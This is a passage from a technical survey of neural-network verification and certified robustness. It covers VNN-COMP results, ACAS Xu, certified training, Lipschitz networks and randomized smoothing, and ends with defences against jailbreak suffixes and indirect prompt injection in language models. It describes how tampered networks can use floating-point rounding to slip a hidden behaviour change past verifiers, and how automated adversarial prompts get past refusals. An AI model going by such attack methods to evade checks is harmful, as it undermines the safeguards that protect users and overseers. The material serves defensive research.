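Setting z to 1 forces h = a, and setting it to 0 forces h = 0. The solver finds that the smallest margin satisfying all the constraints is −0.1, and returns the input that produces it. Szász and colleagues note that some tools first run a method that needs less computation to find ReLUs that are always on or always off, since those need no z.

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats a ReLU's input and output as separate variables, lets them disagree for a while, and repairs them one at a time. A simplified run on the example at ε = 0.3 looks for a point where the margin is zero or less, so h1 + h2 must be at most 0.5:

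1. Start at (1, 0.5). Both ReLU inputs are 0.5, and h1 and h2 are provisionally 0. The inequality holds, but neither ReLU is right.
2. Repair the first ReLU by raising h1 to 0.5. The sum is now exactly 0.5, which is still allowed.
3. Raising h2 as well would break the limit, so repair the second ReLU by lowering its input to 0. This moves the point to (0.75, 0.25).
4. Both ReLUs are now right and the margin is zero, so the two labels tie and the property fails.

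If the repairs keep undoing one another, Reluplex splits on the ReLU that causes the trouble.

Both methods are complete in theory but can take an extremely long time, because Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. One VNN-COMP benchmark turns logic puzzles, which are just as hard in general, into networks. The task in each puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, such as "p or q or not r". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(r − p − q) equals 1 if this clause fails and 0 otherwise. The network adds up one such neuron per clause, so the total is zero only for a solution. Other neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1, for example by computing x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only at the two ends. A verifier that determines whether any input meets all these conditions has therefore solved the puzzle.

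### VNN-COMP 2025

In VNN-COMP, the organisers run every tool themselves on rented computers of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none for running out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong result. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, then add up each tool's scaled scores. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it.

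*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 16 regular and nine extra benchmarks. Alpha-beta-CROWN won, settling 2,575 of the 2,699 regular queries, or 95%. NeuralSAT settled 90% and PyRAT 78%. These shares depend heavily on the mix of queries. Two fifths of the queries concerned safeNLP, a benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers with 128 hidden neurons, and alpha-beta-CROWN settled all of those. It settled 64.5% of the queries on CIFAR-100 networks with a few million parameters. The designers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark had removed the images that were easy to verify, so neither figure is a certified accuracy.

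The number of wrong results depended on how much rounding error the organisers allowed. Some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. The organisers therefore published two sets of results. They counted 62 wrong results across all tools when a counterexample had to break the property with no margin for error on a rerun, and 495 when they allowed an error of one millionth. Alpha-beta-CROWN had none under either rule.

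The exact rule let many false proofs through. On safeNLP, alpha-beta-CROWN earned credit for 647 counterexamples and SobolBox for 795 proofs. The benchmark had only 1,080 queries, so the two tools earned points for opposite answers on at least 362 of them. SobolBox relies on sampling, and its developer describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". Another benchmark consisted of 50 queries with hidden counterexamples, yet two tools earned credit for 30 proofs on it under the exact rule. On CIFAR-100, NNV came first under the exact rule with 190 proofs. Under the other rule, 19 of those counted as wrong and NNV scored zero. For larger networks, NNV can use a method with only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

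### The July 2026 competition

The 2026 competition had 13 ranked tools and 3,373 regular queries in 24 benchmarks. The table shows the top four tools and SuperSimple, which is deliberately basic. SuperSimple runs a projected gradient descent attack, then tries linear bounds, and never splits the problem into smaller cases.

| Tool | Queries settled | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
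| alpha-beta-CROWN | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. The comparison is not quite fair because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, but it suggests that an ordinary attack finds most counterexamples and that harder techniques are needed mainly for proofs.

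Two researchers at Stony Brook University had the AI coding tool Claude Code write the newcomer, Vibecheck, over two months. It finished close behind a verifier that builds on years of published research. None of its results were counted as wrong, but this means only that no other tool refuted them.

"Wrong results" include invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. The tool Agate had 955 wrong results, largely because a late bug garbled the counterexamples it wrote out. The organisers also changed the rounding rule again. A counterexample must now lie exactly inside the input region. If its output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool gets full points, but the organisers can't use the result to mark another tool's proof wrong. Two tools can therefore still earn points for opposite answers, though only in borderline cases.

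Network size still limits verification. The competition's vision transformers have about 70,000 parameters and roughly 60% clean accuracy, and its queries about them allow changes of only 1/255. In 2025, alpha-beta-CROWN settled 62.5% of those queries, after the designers had removed the easiest ones. It settled all 18 queries about VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters, but some of those let the attacker change only a single pixel. Even some networks trained to be easy to certify are hard to verify on every input. On one of them, alpha-beta-CROWN ran out of time on 14% of test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

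### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known verification case is ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The original design looked up its advice in a very large table, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace it. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

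Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in 2017. One of them says that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not output "clear of conflict". Such a property covers a range of encounters, whereas a robustness query covers only a small ball around one image. The verifier can also prove it without being given the correct output for every encounter.

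VNN-COMP checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. The first attempts took between seconds and days per query, and some never finished. In 2025, with a limit of 116 seconds, three tools settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Three tools did so again in 2026, with the same totals. SuperSimple settled only about half, so splitting matters even for networks this small. Having only five inputs helps, because a verifier can split the inputs themselves.

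The 47 counterexamples are at least as useful as the proofs, since each one is a specific encounter in which a network's output violates a rule written for it. They do not show that two aircraft would collide, because each query concerns a single piece of advice, while a real encounter involves a series of them and depends on how the aircraft respond. Some tools, such as CORA, can analyse a network together with the vehicle it controls, which is a harder problem.

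Engineers can now repeat this work without a research group. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* takes users through these checks. It is an example in the documentation for the 2026 version of MATLAB, a widely used engineering program.

### When the deployed network differs from the proof

All these proofs treat the network as a formula over real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 instead of the 1 it gives in the 64-bit format. The order of operations also matters, because 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in either format.

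Szász and colleagues exploited this in a classifier for handwritten digits. They added a neuron that computes a sum of this kind and a hidden mechanism that changes the classifier's answers when the sum has a certain value. One version had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The accuracy of another depended on the order of addition, which varies with the hardware, the software library and even the number of images processed together. On the same graphics processor with the same library, this version's accuracy was 0.11% for one image at a time and 98.11% for batches of ten.

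The researchers then gave the networks to eight verifiers, including two from the CROWN family, in ten set-ups. A verifier passed only if it refused to call any of 100 test images stable. Every set-up failed on the network that reacts to precision. Every set-up also failed on the hardest order-sensitive network, whose extra neuron computes

1 + 1 + … + 1 + ω − ω,

with 512 ones, where ω is 2^24 in 32-bit arithmetic and 2^53 in 64-bit. Adding from left to right gives 512. If ω comes first, each 1 disappears in rounding and the result is 0. A verifier that adds from left to right finds that the answer is exactly 512 and has no reason to consider 0.

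These attacks require someone to tamper with the network before the defender verifies it, so they are most relevant to a defender who receives a network from somebody else. None of the eight environments that the researchers tried triggered the hardest attack. A defender can avoid the precision attack by verifying in the precision that the deployed network will use, but the order of additions is harder to control. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are sound if they follow exactly the same order, precision and rounding as the deployed network, but many systems do not add in a fixed order. The researchers know of no verifier that is sound for those systems.

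### Proofs that allow for rounding

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested how much rounding matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. It used a certifier based on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input. The certifier declares an input stable within an l2 radius ε if its margin is greater than L × ε. For the small network above, L is 2 and the point (1, 0.5) has a margin of 0.5, so the point passes at a radius of 0.2, where L × ε is 0.4. The certifier had a computer-checked proof of correctness, but only for real-number arithmetic.

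Murray found false certificates on all three ordinary image models tested, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found none at the radii researchers normally use. Rounding errors in these models are tiny compared with the margins, so they rarely matter in practice.

A small change to the weights can make rounding errors matter. Murray added a million to every neuron in a digit classifier's last hidden layer and had the output layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so small differences get lost. If the small network above added a million to its margin and then subtracted it, a margin of 0.02 would become zero. The altered classifier still had 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. Murray's search found counterexamples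 to 24 of those certificates. Similar changes to a model for clothing images and one for CIFAR-10 led to 204 and 370 refuted certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued.

Murray's solution is to require the margin to exceed L × ε plus an allowance for the most that rounding could change the outputs anywhere in the ball. Allowances like this can also cover changes in the order of addition, because a standard limit on the rounding error of a sum depends on the number and sizes of its terms but not on their order. For the neuron with 512 ones, that limit is about 1,026 in 32-bit arithmetic, so a check that used it would have to allow for a result of 0 as well as 512.

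The new check rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted and took milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor. It certified slightly fewer inputs than the original on every model except the CIFAR-10 one, where the loss was larger. Measuring the model's rounding errors in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment recovered most of that loss. Murray knew of only one other public verifier, ERAN, that allows for rounding in networks of this size. ERAN's version for graphics processors lost most of its certificates on most of the models in 32-bit arithmetic.

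Murray's certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks, which excludes the convolutional networks and transformers that lead the robustness leaderboards. A proof checker has confirmed the mathematics, but the program that issues the certificates is ordinary Python code that nobody has formally verified. PyRAT, another verifier, allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers. The VNN-COMP organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would catch bugs in the verifier but not differences between the formula and the deployed network.

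## Building a model that issues its own certificates

Most robust networks are hard to verify because they were not trained to be easy to verify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a small CIFAR-10 network with ordinary adversarial training. The network kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack at an l-infinity radius of 2/255, but a verifier given up to ten minutes per image could certify only 1.2% of the images tested.

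Defenders can do much better if they plan for proof from the start. Certified training produces networks that a verifier can check, while Lipschitz-bounded networks and randomized smoothing need no separate verifier. These methods lower clean accuracy, take more computing time, or both. Their certificates show only that an answer is stable, so a certified answer can still be wrong.

### Training on a bound

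Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training minimises an upper bound. For each training image, the defender computes a lower bound on the correct label's margin over each of the other labels, then calculates the loss as if an attacker could reach all those lower bounds at once.

In the previous section's small network, at the point (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.2, the smallest possible margin m is 0.1, but interval bounds guarantee only −0.3. With two labels, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), so the true worst-case loss is 0.644 and the upper bound on it is 0.854. Training can lower this loss bound without making the network more robust. For example, it could turn both hidden neurons into ReLU(x1 − 0.5). The margin near this point would still be 2x1 − 1.5, but the interval bound on the margin would rise from −0.3 to 0.1, which proves stability.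 However, the new network ignores x2, so it will lose accuracy if x2 matters for other inputs.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) found that in real networks, too, interval training tightens the bounds but strongly restricts what the network can learn. Wider networks improved the results, while deeper ones did not.

### Why looser bounds can train better

Training with interval bounds can give higher certified accuracy than training with linear bounds, even though linear bounds are usually much tighter. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* when they trained the same MNIST network with several kinds of bound. At an l-infinity radius of 0.3, certified accuracy was 86.8% with interval bounds and 70.2% with the linear bounds of CROWN.

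One reason is that some tight bounds jump when the weights change slightly. CROWN chooses between two lower lines for an unstable ReLU with input a and output h. It uses h ≥ 0 if the input's range reaches at least as far below zero as above it, and h ≥ a otherwise. If the input lies between −1 and 0.99, the lower bound on h is 0. If a tiny change in the weights moves the upper end to 1.01, the bound drops to −1. The gradient doesn't reflect this jump, so a training step that should reduce the loss can raise it. Other tight bounds don't jump but respond so unevenly to changes in the weights that the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a training step.

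Jovanović and colleagues also proved that a perfect training algorithm would do at least as well with strictly tighter bounds. One method they tested, hBox, gives strictly tighter bounds than interval bounds but reached only 83.7%, so the problem must lie in the search for good weights. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) tries to solve this by smoothing the loss.

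### Mixing bounds with attacks

Interval training alone reduces accuracy too much, so recent methods combine it with adversarial training. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises

α × (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) × (loss under attack).

With α at 0.5, the loss for the small network is 0.749 if the attack finds the worst point. This mixed loss may be lower than the true worst loss, but the certificates are still valid because a verifier checks the network after training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best published results for interval training were 68.06% clean accuracy and 56.18% certified accuracy. The best for MTL-IBP were 78.82% clean and 64.41% certified.

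De Palma improved a similar mixture by also training the network to imitate the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained teacher. The table compares the teacher and student, which have the same seven-layer architecture. Certified accuracy was measured on the first 500 test images.

| Radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
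| 2/255 | student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

At 8/255, the student loses 23 points of clean accuracy in exchange for its certificates. Verification is also slow. De Palma estimated that checking the whole test set at 2/255 would take about 30 hours, compared with about five hours to train both networks.

It is unclear whether the student should copy the teacher's hidden layer or its output. De Palma got better results from copying the hidden layer, but Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, found that copying the output gave up to 5.4 points more certified accuracy. The results may differ because De Palma's output version applied the teacher's signal to the interval bounds, while Melis and colleagues kept it out of them.

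Small improvements in this field may come from tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned several methods automatically with the same budget and compared them over a range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. They found that recent progress was smaller than reported, especially at larger radii, and that no method was best across the whole range. De Palma also followed the field's custom of tuning on the test images. This can make the reported accuracies slightly higher than they would be on new images, though it doesn't invalidate any certificate.

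### A radius from the score margin

A Lipschitz-bounded network limits how fast its scores can change. If its Lipschitz constant is L, moving the input by an l2 distance r moves the list of scores by at most L × r. Suppose the top label leads the runner-up by a margin M. The shortest way to close this gap is to lower the top score by M/2 and raise the other by M/2, which moves the scores by

√((M/2)² + (M/2)²) = M/√2.

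The label cannot change while L × r is smaller than this, so the certified radius is

r = M / (L√2).

A margin of 0.5 and a constant of 1 give a radius of about 0.35. (Murray's certifier had no √2 because its constant limited the margin itself.) Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that computing this certificate takes only one run of the network.

The formula is of little use for an ordinary network, because the simplest estimate of L is the product of all the layers' constants. If 20 layers each have a constant of 2, the product is about a million, and a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.000007. Dividing the scores by a million wouldn't help, because it would shrink the margin as much as L.

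Designers therefore usually keep every layer's constant at 1. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Orthogonal matrices are a popular choice because they leave all lengths unchanged. Some designers add a training penalty that pushes the matrices towards orthogonality, but this makes them only approximately orthogonal. Others calculate each matrix with a formula that always gives an orthogonal one, or restrict each training step to orthogonal matrices.

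The network must also learn large margins. Certifying an l2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, requires a margin of 0.2, so the training loss penalises anything smaller. But a large margin doesn't guarantee a large certified radius unless the Lipschitz constant L is small too. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on an image, yet a change of about 0.07 was enough to reach the decision boundary. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

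In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach up to two billion parameters. They kept the matrices orthogonal at each training step and replaced convolutions with an operation that shifts part of the data by one position, which also preserves lengths.

| Dataset | l2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
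| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 model used synthetic images as extra training data. The two ImageNet rows come from separate models, each trained for its own radius. At a radius of 1, the best earlier Lipschitz network in the paper's comparison had 14.2% certified accuracy.

Standard transformers can't use this method because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Errors in the certifier are another risk. The power method, a common way to estimate the most a matrix can stretch a vector, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. If it gives 1 when the true constant is 1.25, a margin of 0.5 appears to certify a radius of 0.35 instead of 0.28. Brau and colleagues describe researchers who exploited flaws in one published certifier. It certified 98.42% of MNIST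 test images at an l2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance for an even larger share.

### Certifying by vote

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, because it relies only on the classifier's answers to noisy copies of the input. The standard procedure comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019):

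1. Choose a noise level σ and an acceptable chance of error α, such as 0.5 and 0.001.
2. Add random Gaussian noise to 100 copies of the input, classify them, and call the most common label A.
3. Classify a fresh set of noisy copies, often 100,000, and count the votes for A. Reusing the first set would bias the count towards A.
4. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the true probability that a noisy copy gets the label A. The bound may be wrong with probability at most α.
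5. If p is above 0.5, return A with its certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The radius in the l2 norm is

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. If 99,100 of 100,000 copies get the label A, p is about 0.99. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The formula works because smoothing itself imposes a Lipschitz limit. Brau and colleagues note that, for any classifier, Φ⁻¹ of a label's true probability can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. An attacker who moves the input by r can therefore lower A's value from 2.33 to no less than 2.33 − r/0.5. This stays above zero while r is below 1.16, so A still has more than half of the probability.

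Certifying a large radius takes many votes, even when they are unanimous. With α at 0.001, the defender needs 688 unanimous votes to establish a lower bound of 0.99. The table gives the largest possible radius for σ = 0.5.

| Votes, all for the same label | Lower bound p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

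Using 100,000 votes per image on one graphics processor, Cohen and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image. Cullen and colleagues point out that a defender can spread the votes over any number of processors. Adding more noise also raises the largest radius that can be certified, but it makes the noisy copies harder to classify.

At an α of 0.001, up to ten certificates in 10,000 may be too large. The certificate also applies only to the label that would win with unlimited votes. Near the edge of the radius, an attacker can bring the vote close to a tie, so a system that takes only a few votes may return the wrong label.

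### Removing the noise before each vote

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy copies. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), by Salman and colleagues, instead placed a separately trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), by Carlini, Tramèr and others, used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser.

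The defender first matches the smoothing noise to a step of the diffusion process. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on the diffusion model's scale of −1 to 1. At the matching step, a_t, the share of the image's variance that remains, equals 1/(1 + 1²), or 0.5. The defender multiplies the noisy image by √0.5, removes the noise in a single pass and classifies the result. The predicted class counts as one vote, and the rest of the procedure is unchanged.

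Unlike DiffPure, denoised smoothing counts votes and calculates a radius. The radius is valid however well the denoiser works, although a poor denoiser gives class A fewer votes and therefore a smaller radius.

On ImageNet, the diffusion version had 71% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues' method. Part of this gain came from a larger and newer classifier. At a radius of 1, the diffusion version had 54%, more than twice LipNeXt's 22.4%. But LipNeXt needs only one run per certificate, with no risk of sampling error.

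### Certificates against patches

A small l2 radius gives no protection against a printed sticker. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020), Levine and Feizi replaced the noisy copies with narrow strips of the image. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so it has 32 vertical strips of width 4 if strips can wrap around the edge. The classifier receives one strip at a time and votes on each.

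A patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips. In each, the attacker may move a vote from the leading label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. Any lead of more than 16 votes is therefore safe. If the vote is 25 to 7, the attacker can reduce the lead from 18 to 2 but cannot change the result. The guarantee holds whatever the patch looks like and wherever it is, and there is no sampling error because the defender counts every strip. For 5-by-5 patches, the method had about 84% clean and 58% certified accuracy.

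*PatchCleanser* (2022), by Xiang and colleagues, covers parts of the image with masks, chosen so that at least one completely hides an adversarial patch. It certifies an image if the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks. On ImageNet, it had 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 62.1% certified accuracy against one square patch covering 2% of the image. The certificate does not cover patches larger than the defender planned for.

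### Certified and measured accuracy compared

The best certified accuracy is still well below the best accuracy under attack at the same norm and radius. The table gives results for CIFAR-10. The l-infinity certificate comes from SortNet, a Lipschitz network designed for that norm, and the l2 certificate comes from smoothing with a diffusion denoiser.

| Norm and radius | Best accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
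|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 73.71% | 40.39% |
| l2, 0.5 | 84.86% | about 65% |

LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at an l2 radius of 0.42, so its certified accuracy at 0.5 must be lower. SortNet's clean accuracy is 54.84%, compared with 93.68% for the adversarially trained model in the same row. De Palma notes that generated training images can raise SortNet's certified accuracy further.

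Most of the 33-point l-infinity gap probably comes from the bigger networks and extra data behind the best adversarially trained models, rather than from requiring a proof. Certified training has not yet been able to use these as effectively. When De Palma used the same small architecture for both kinds of training, accuracy under attack was 41.62% and certified accuracy was 35.8%, a gap of only about six points.

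### A stable answer can be wrong

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates guarantee less security than users are likely to assume. A certificate does not show that the label is correct or that nobody has altered the input. For example, the toy edge detector from the first section gives its original image a score of 0.1 and a certified l-infinity radius of 0.025. If an attacker changes each pixel by 0.05, the score becomes −0.1 and the label changes to "flat". The altered image also has a certified radius of 0.025, so a user cannot tell from the certificates which image was altered.

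Their example is a classifier that gives every input the same label with a probability of 0.75. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 would certify every input at a radius of 0.34, although the classifier ignores its input. They worry that such a "guarantee" could lead an operator to neglect other protections.

Certified accuracy counts only test images that the model labels correctly, so the constant classifier scores only 10% on ten equally common classes. The edge image does not count towards certified accuracy at 0.05 either, because its radius is too small. De Palma's student network had 64.60% certified accuracy on the full test set at 2/255. No attacker limited to that radius can push its accuracy on those images below that figure, and its certified accuracy on new images of the same kind should be within about a percentage point.

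An operator can also use a certificate to assess a single input of unknown origin. If the certified radius is larger than the attacker's whole budget, the unaltered original lies inside that radius, and the model must give it the same label. An attack therefore cannot have changed the prediction, and any error is the model's own. Cullen and colleagues accept that such an attacker cannot change the prediction, but stress that the prediction may still be wrong.

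Such errors could be common. The student network mislabels 18.45% of clean images. If it were stable on all of those images, 22% of its certified answers would be wrong, and the figure for the 8/255 version would be 56%. The true shares are probably lower, because a model's mistakes often lie near a decision boundary, but published certified accuracies do not measure them. An operator can check how far to trust certified answers by measuring how many of them are correct on labelled data.

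The reply is weaker against attackers who can choose which image to alter, because certified accuracy is an average over the test set. Under AutoAttack, the student network mislabels about 29% of images. An attacker with ten random images to choose from would have a 97% chance of finding at least one that the network mislabels when altered. Certified accuracy is therefore most useful when the attacker has to alter whatever inputs arrive, for example by tampering with a camera, and less useful when one success is enough.

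Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing where adversarial examples cannot be, and recommend that only trusted users see them. An operator can log the radii for staff instead of returning them with each answer. This hides the radii from an attacker who can only send queries, but a white-box attacker can compute them anyway.

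## Applying the four goals to language models

The defences described so far protect a classifier with one correct label per input against an attacker who changes a real input slightly. A large language model writes text in reply to a prompt. There is usually no single correct reply, and no original input that the attacker must stay close to. The attacker instead tries to get an answer that the developer has forbidden, such as help with making a weapon, or to make the model follow a hostile instruction planted in something it processes. All four goals still apply, but not equally well. Separate classifiers that screen prompts and answers have been the most practical defence, while proofs cover changes to only a few words.

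### What replaces the small change

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can replace a token but cannot change it slightly. The number of changed tokens can serve as a distance between two texts, but it is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence with one token, while a complete rewrite can preserve it.

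An attacker who writes the whole prompt also has no original input to preserve. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, applied the standard image defences to language models. They point out that people don't inspect prompts, so an invisible attack has little value, and that the only limit on length is how much text the model can read. They propose limiting the attacker's computation instead, to 513,000 model evaluations in their tests. At the time, attacks on text needed five or six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. But a computation limit is less stable than a norm ball, because a better search method can achieve much more with the same number of evaluations.

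They also suggest aiming for robustness against attackers who don't know the model's parameters. An attacker who has the parameters can retrain the model to stop refusing, and then doesn't need an adversarial example.

Vassilev and colleagues separate direct prompting, where the attacker is the user, from indirect prompt injection, where the attacker plants instructions in material that the model processes for somebody else. Indirect injection does have an original to preserve, which is the user's request. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that an attacker controls, the request stays fixed and the model should still carry it out. The perturbation set is that request combined with every page the attacker could write, which is well defined but enormous.

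For forbidden answers, the robust promise becomes

M(x′) is not in H, for every prompt x′ the attacker can send,

where M(x′) is the model's answer and H is the set of forbidden answers. A model that refuses everything keeps this promise, so the defender must also report how often it refuses harmless requests. That rate is easier to measure than the other. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two language models from different families as judges of other models' answers. They largely agreed on how often a model refused harmless requests, but differed substantially on how often it gave harmful help. A published attack success rate therefore depends partly on the judge.

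### Image defences tried on text

Jain and colleagues tested their defences against an attack that adds 20 tokens, found by automated search, to a forbidden request. The attack succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 96% on Guanaco-7B, two small open models.

Their detector was a perplexity filter. Such attacks usually produce gibberish, which a language model finds improbable. For a prompt of n tokens, the filter computes

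log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

and flags the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. Suppose 30 ordinary tokens have a probability of 0.2 each and ten gibberish tokens have 0.001. The ordinary tokens contribute 1.6 each and the gibberish 6.9, but the average over the whole prompt is only 2.9. A second version of the filter therefore checks windows of ten tokens, and here it would find one that scores 6.9.

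Across five models, the plain filter let through at most 1% of the attacks and the windowed filter none. However, the plain filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter 8.9%. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about one in 890 of the windowed filter's alarms would be real. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to drop so many harmless prompts, and suggest passing flagged ones to another defence. The filters detect odd text, not harm, and the threshold was set so that every forbidden request in the test set would pass with nothing added to it.

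Paraphrasing is the counterpart of input reconstruction, with another model (here ChatGPT) rewriting the prompt before it reaches the protected model. The table shows how often the models complied with forbidden requests.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked, then paraphrased | Not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

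Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the attack's effect on the first two models, but it could not make Alpaca refuse requests that the model would have answered without the attack. An image purifier has the same limit, since it preserves the classifier's own mistakes. Paraphrasing also lowered performance on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of ordinary instructions, by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. ChatGPT sometimes answered the prompt instead of rewriting it. Paraphrasing is less suited to indirect injection, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning of a hostile instruction written in plain English.

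Retokenisation is a milder kind of rewriting that keeps the text unchanged but randomly splits it into different tokens, for example "study" and "ing" instead of "studying". This cut the attack's success to 52% on both Vicuna and Guanaco, but did not help Falcon. It also raised the share of forbidden requests that Vicuna complied with when there was no attack from 6% to 11%, perhaps because the model had learned to refuse only normally split text. Jain and colleagues suggested using random splits during training as well. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports that such training substantially improves robustness to unusual splits and to attacks that exploit them.

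Adversarial training did worst. Finding one attack string could take hours on several processors, compared with a few gradient steps for an image, so Jain and colleagues trained on human-written harmful prompts paired with refusals. The attack still succeeded at least 95% of the time. A variant that also pushed the model away from harmful answers made it repeat the same token. These results are weak evidence about true adversarial training, because none of the training prompts came from the attack used in the test.

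Filtering and rewriting looked stronger for text than they had for images. Jain and colleagues attributed this to the weakness of search methods for text, and warned that it might not last. Adaptive testing has found ways past every kind of defence in this section that lacks a formal proof. When attacks get past a deployed classifier, its developers retrain it. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that one retrained classifier blocks over 99% of uses of a technique that had got past the launch version.

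### Training against internal changes

Latent adversarial training avoids the slow search for prompts by attacking the model's internal activations during training. Activations are continuous, so the defender can again use gradient steps inside a small ball. A related method, short-circuiting, also avoids the search by training the model to divert the internal states that lead to harmful answers. However, a ball of activations doesn't correspond to any known set of prompts, so resistance to attacks inside it doesn't guarantee resistance to the prompts an attacker can type.

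Developers also test trained models for resistance to hostile instructions in material the models read. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark. An operator can use this to compare the model with Anthropic's earlier ones, but not to estimate how often an attack would succeed.

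### Screening prompts and answers

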